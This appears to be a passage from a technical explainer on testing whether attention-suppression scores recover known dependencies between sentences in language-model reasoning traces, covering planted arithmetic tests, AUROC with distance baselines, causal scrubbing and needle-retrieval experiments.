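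The program must use each value in at most one later calculation. If another sentence before sentence 6 read "S is R plus 20, which is 975", the model could recover R by subtracting 20, without reading sentence 3. The program should also vary the order of the sentences, so that some true sources come just before their targets and others come 20 sentences earlier. The researcher should keep only calculations for which the intact model gives the right value a high probability, such as 95%, because a calculation the model can't do won't show whether suppression can detect what it used.

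Scoring only the tokens of the result gives the clearest test. In "V is R minus 281", the model can't know which variable the program will choose next, and hiding any earlier sentence may change its guess. But researchers normally average over the whole sentence, so that average is worth computing too. If the result-only score identifies the true links and the average doesn't, the error comes from the averaging rather than the suppression.

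Some texts should repeat a value. For example, the program could add "Remember that R is 955" between sentences 3 and 6. Hiding only one of the two statements may then have almost no effect, because the model can still get the value from the other (overdetermination). Hiding both should restore the minimum of 6.43 nats. These texts need a separate analysis because both statements are usable sources, so it isn't clear whether a low score for one of them is a mistake.

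The model should also solve some of the problems in its own words. A program can check which variable each line of the working uses, because the correct values are unique. This makes the test more like a real trace, but the working is more repetitive and the experimenter has less control over the distances.

All of these links pass numbers from one sentence to another, but many interesting sentences in reasoning traces are plans or doubts. A researcher could plant a plan by choosing a rule at random, such as "Write every result from here on in brackets", and the bracket would then be the decisive token. This test would not cover plans that influence the reasoning less mechanically, and it is hard to see how anyone could plant those with equal certainty.

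### AUROC and the distance-only baseline

A measure is useful here if true links tend to score higher than false ones. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Ties count as half. If the n₊ true links have scores aᵢ and the n₋ false links have scores bⱼ, then:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i>b_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[a_i=b_j]\right)$$

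The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three true links score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four false links score 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are each higher than all four false links' scores, and 0.2 is higher than only the two scores of 0.1. The true link therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs of a true and a false link, or about 0.83.

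Ranking by distance alone could match this result. Suppose the true links span 1, 2 and 6 sentences, and the false ones 4, 5, 8 and 9. Ranking the sentence pairs by closeness, without running the model, also gives 10 wins out of 12. In that case, the suppression scores do no better than a rule that sentences depend on what came shortly before.

Every test needs a distance-only baseline. In a planted text, the researcher can bring the baseline's AUROC close to 0.5 by giving true and false links the same spread of distances. In natural traces the AUROC will be high, because most sentences follow from their neighbours.

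AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so taking the logarithm of a finished score doesn't change it. It is better to compute AUROC separately for each target and then average, so that differences in the model's confidence between targets don't affect the result. For the confidence interval, the researcher should resample whole texts rather than single pairs, because pairs from the same text aren't independent.

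AUROC can overstate how well a method works when true links are rare. Suppose a trace has 700 true links among 103,000 pairs, and a threshold selects 80% of the true links and only 2% of the false ones. The selection then contains 560 true links and about 2,050 false ones, so nearly four out of five selected links are wrong. Precision (the share of selected links that are true) and recall (the share of true links selected) show this problem directly, so researchers should report them as well.

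### The result on natural traces

There seem to be very few tests of sentence-level suppression against known links. In the most direct one, Lee and colleagues used suppression scores to predict the links in *ReasoningFlow* for traces that the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote on AIME 2024 problems. They compared precision and recall with two baselines. One selected pairs at random, and the other linked each step to the steps just before it, with the number of steps varied from one upward.

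Suppression did better than random selection but not significantly better than choosing the closest steps. Random selection is easy to beat here because so few pairs of steps are linked. QwQ-32B's traces on these problems averaged about 456 steps, which form roughly 104,000 pairs. Steps averaged between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links across the models and datasets, so fewer than 1% of those pairs are linked.

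Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores predict the links mainly because of distance, and that causal dependencies inside the model don't match the structure of the text. Their result supports the first conclusion better than the second. The scores could fail to match the labels because the model computes its next step differently from how a reader would explain it, because suppression is a poor measure, or because many of the labels are wrong. Language models produced the labels for these traces, and some of the relations, such as a plan and the alternative that replaces it, don't imply that the later step needed any information from the earlier one.

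How the token divergences were combined may also have mattered. Lee and colleagues describe averaging their logarithms. In the removal test by Wei and colleagues, this did worse than averaging without the logarithms.

The comparison also doesn't rule out that suppression provides information that distance doesn't. Two measures can be equally accurate while finding different links. If suppression found the distant links and closeness found the nearby ones, combining them would be more accurate than using either alone. A researcher could check this by fitting one model that predicts the labels from distance alone and another that uses both distance and suppression, then comparing them on new traces. For now, the result is a good reason not to treat a suppression matrix as a record of which sentences in a trace depend on which.

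### Small models with a known algorithm

Planted dependencies are more common in work on small models and single tokens. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each problem lists the connections of a 16-node tree in shuffled order, then a goal and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. Only one such path exists, so we know which connections matter. The model had 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

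The researchers then found that the model's first layer copies the label of each parent node to the position of its child. Each later layer climbs one level up the tree, starting from the goal, so the model has climbed at most five levels by the last layer.

To test this explanation, they used causal scrubbing, which replaces part of a model's computation with the same part from another input that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, the head in layer 3 should supply the node two levels above the goal. They replaced its output with its output on a different tree with the same node in that place. The share of performance that survives, measured by the loss L (a measure of prediction error), is:

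$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

If the loss is 0.1 for the intact model, 2.8 for random guessing and 0.3 for the scrubbed model, the scrubbed model keeps 0.93 of the intact model's improvement over random guessing. In the experiment, this fraction was close to 1 for paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, the explanation held for the first four layers but failed for the heads in the last two, and scrubbing those heads made the model assign high probability to wrong answers.

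This tests an algorithm, not influence scores, and the model is tiny by current standards. But it shows why links that follow from the task can be the wrong ground truth. When the goal is more than five steps away, the model also climbs from other nodes at other token positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, and merges the partial paths at the end. Hiding one of those positions could ruin the prediction even if the token there has no logical connection to the path. An evaluation based on the task would count that link as false, although the model used it.

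*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses a method closer to attention suppression. It tested a model that reasons in six internal vectors instead of written words, on tasks with a known intermediate result. The researchers blocked the answer position from attending to any of the six vectors or the two markers around them, in every layer and head. On examples the model had solved, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%, so the answer depended on something in those positions.

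They then made one position readable at a time. The first to sixth vectors alone restored accuracy to 87%, 97%, 94%, 80%, 47% and 28%, and the closing marker alone to 4%. Since any one of the first four vectors was mostly sufficient, hiding just one of them would probably have changed little. A test that hid one position at a time could therefore have missed a dependency known to exist, so a test with planted dependencies between sentences should include repeated facts.

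*Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also used planted arithmetic to test attention weights, in models that fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. Each example had three sums or products, with two numbers missing from either the same calculation or different ones. In two models, attention between the blanks was higher when they belonged to the same calculation. Two numbers in one calculation are usually also close together, so attention weights need to be compared with the distance-only baseline as much as suppression scores do.

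### Finding a hidden fact in a long text

Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) worked with texts of up to 20,000 tokens in *Stream*. Their method divides a text into blocks of 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence, and lets each block attend only to the k earlier blocks with the strongest attention scores. It then searches for the smallest k that preserves the model's behaviour. To test whether the method keeps the right links, they used a RULER benchmark task in which the model has to retrieve a fact (the "needle") from a known place in a long text.

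Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, could still retrieve two consecutive tokens of the needle with 90% to 96% of its attention links discarded. The links to the needle remained visible in the attention maps. In a text of 1,000 tokens, retrieval worked with k = 6 and failed with k = 3. Subtracting one set of links from the other revealed possible routes from the needle to the output.

The needle is strong ground truth because the researchers chose its position. But they didn't score how well the method separates the needle from the rest of the text. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 31 blocks, and the last query can read six of them in each head. If the needle fits into one block, the other five contain something else. Some of those may be attention sinks or instructions that the model also needs. Reducing k from 6 to 3 removes other links along with those to the needle, so the difference between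 the two sets doesn't establish which links mattered.

The method also often missed needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to more earlier blocks competing for the same k places late in a text, and suggest letting k vary. A baseline that used only distance would do well on these needles, since they are closest to the question.

*Stream* discarded 97% to 99% of links in reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while preserving the model's next two tokens. Blocks that attracted a lot of attention still stood out. But these traces had no known links to check the results against, and the method picked out different receiver heads at different text lengths. Preserving two tokens is a much weaker requirement than preserving the predictions across every later sentence.
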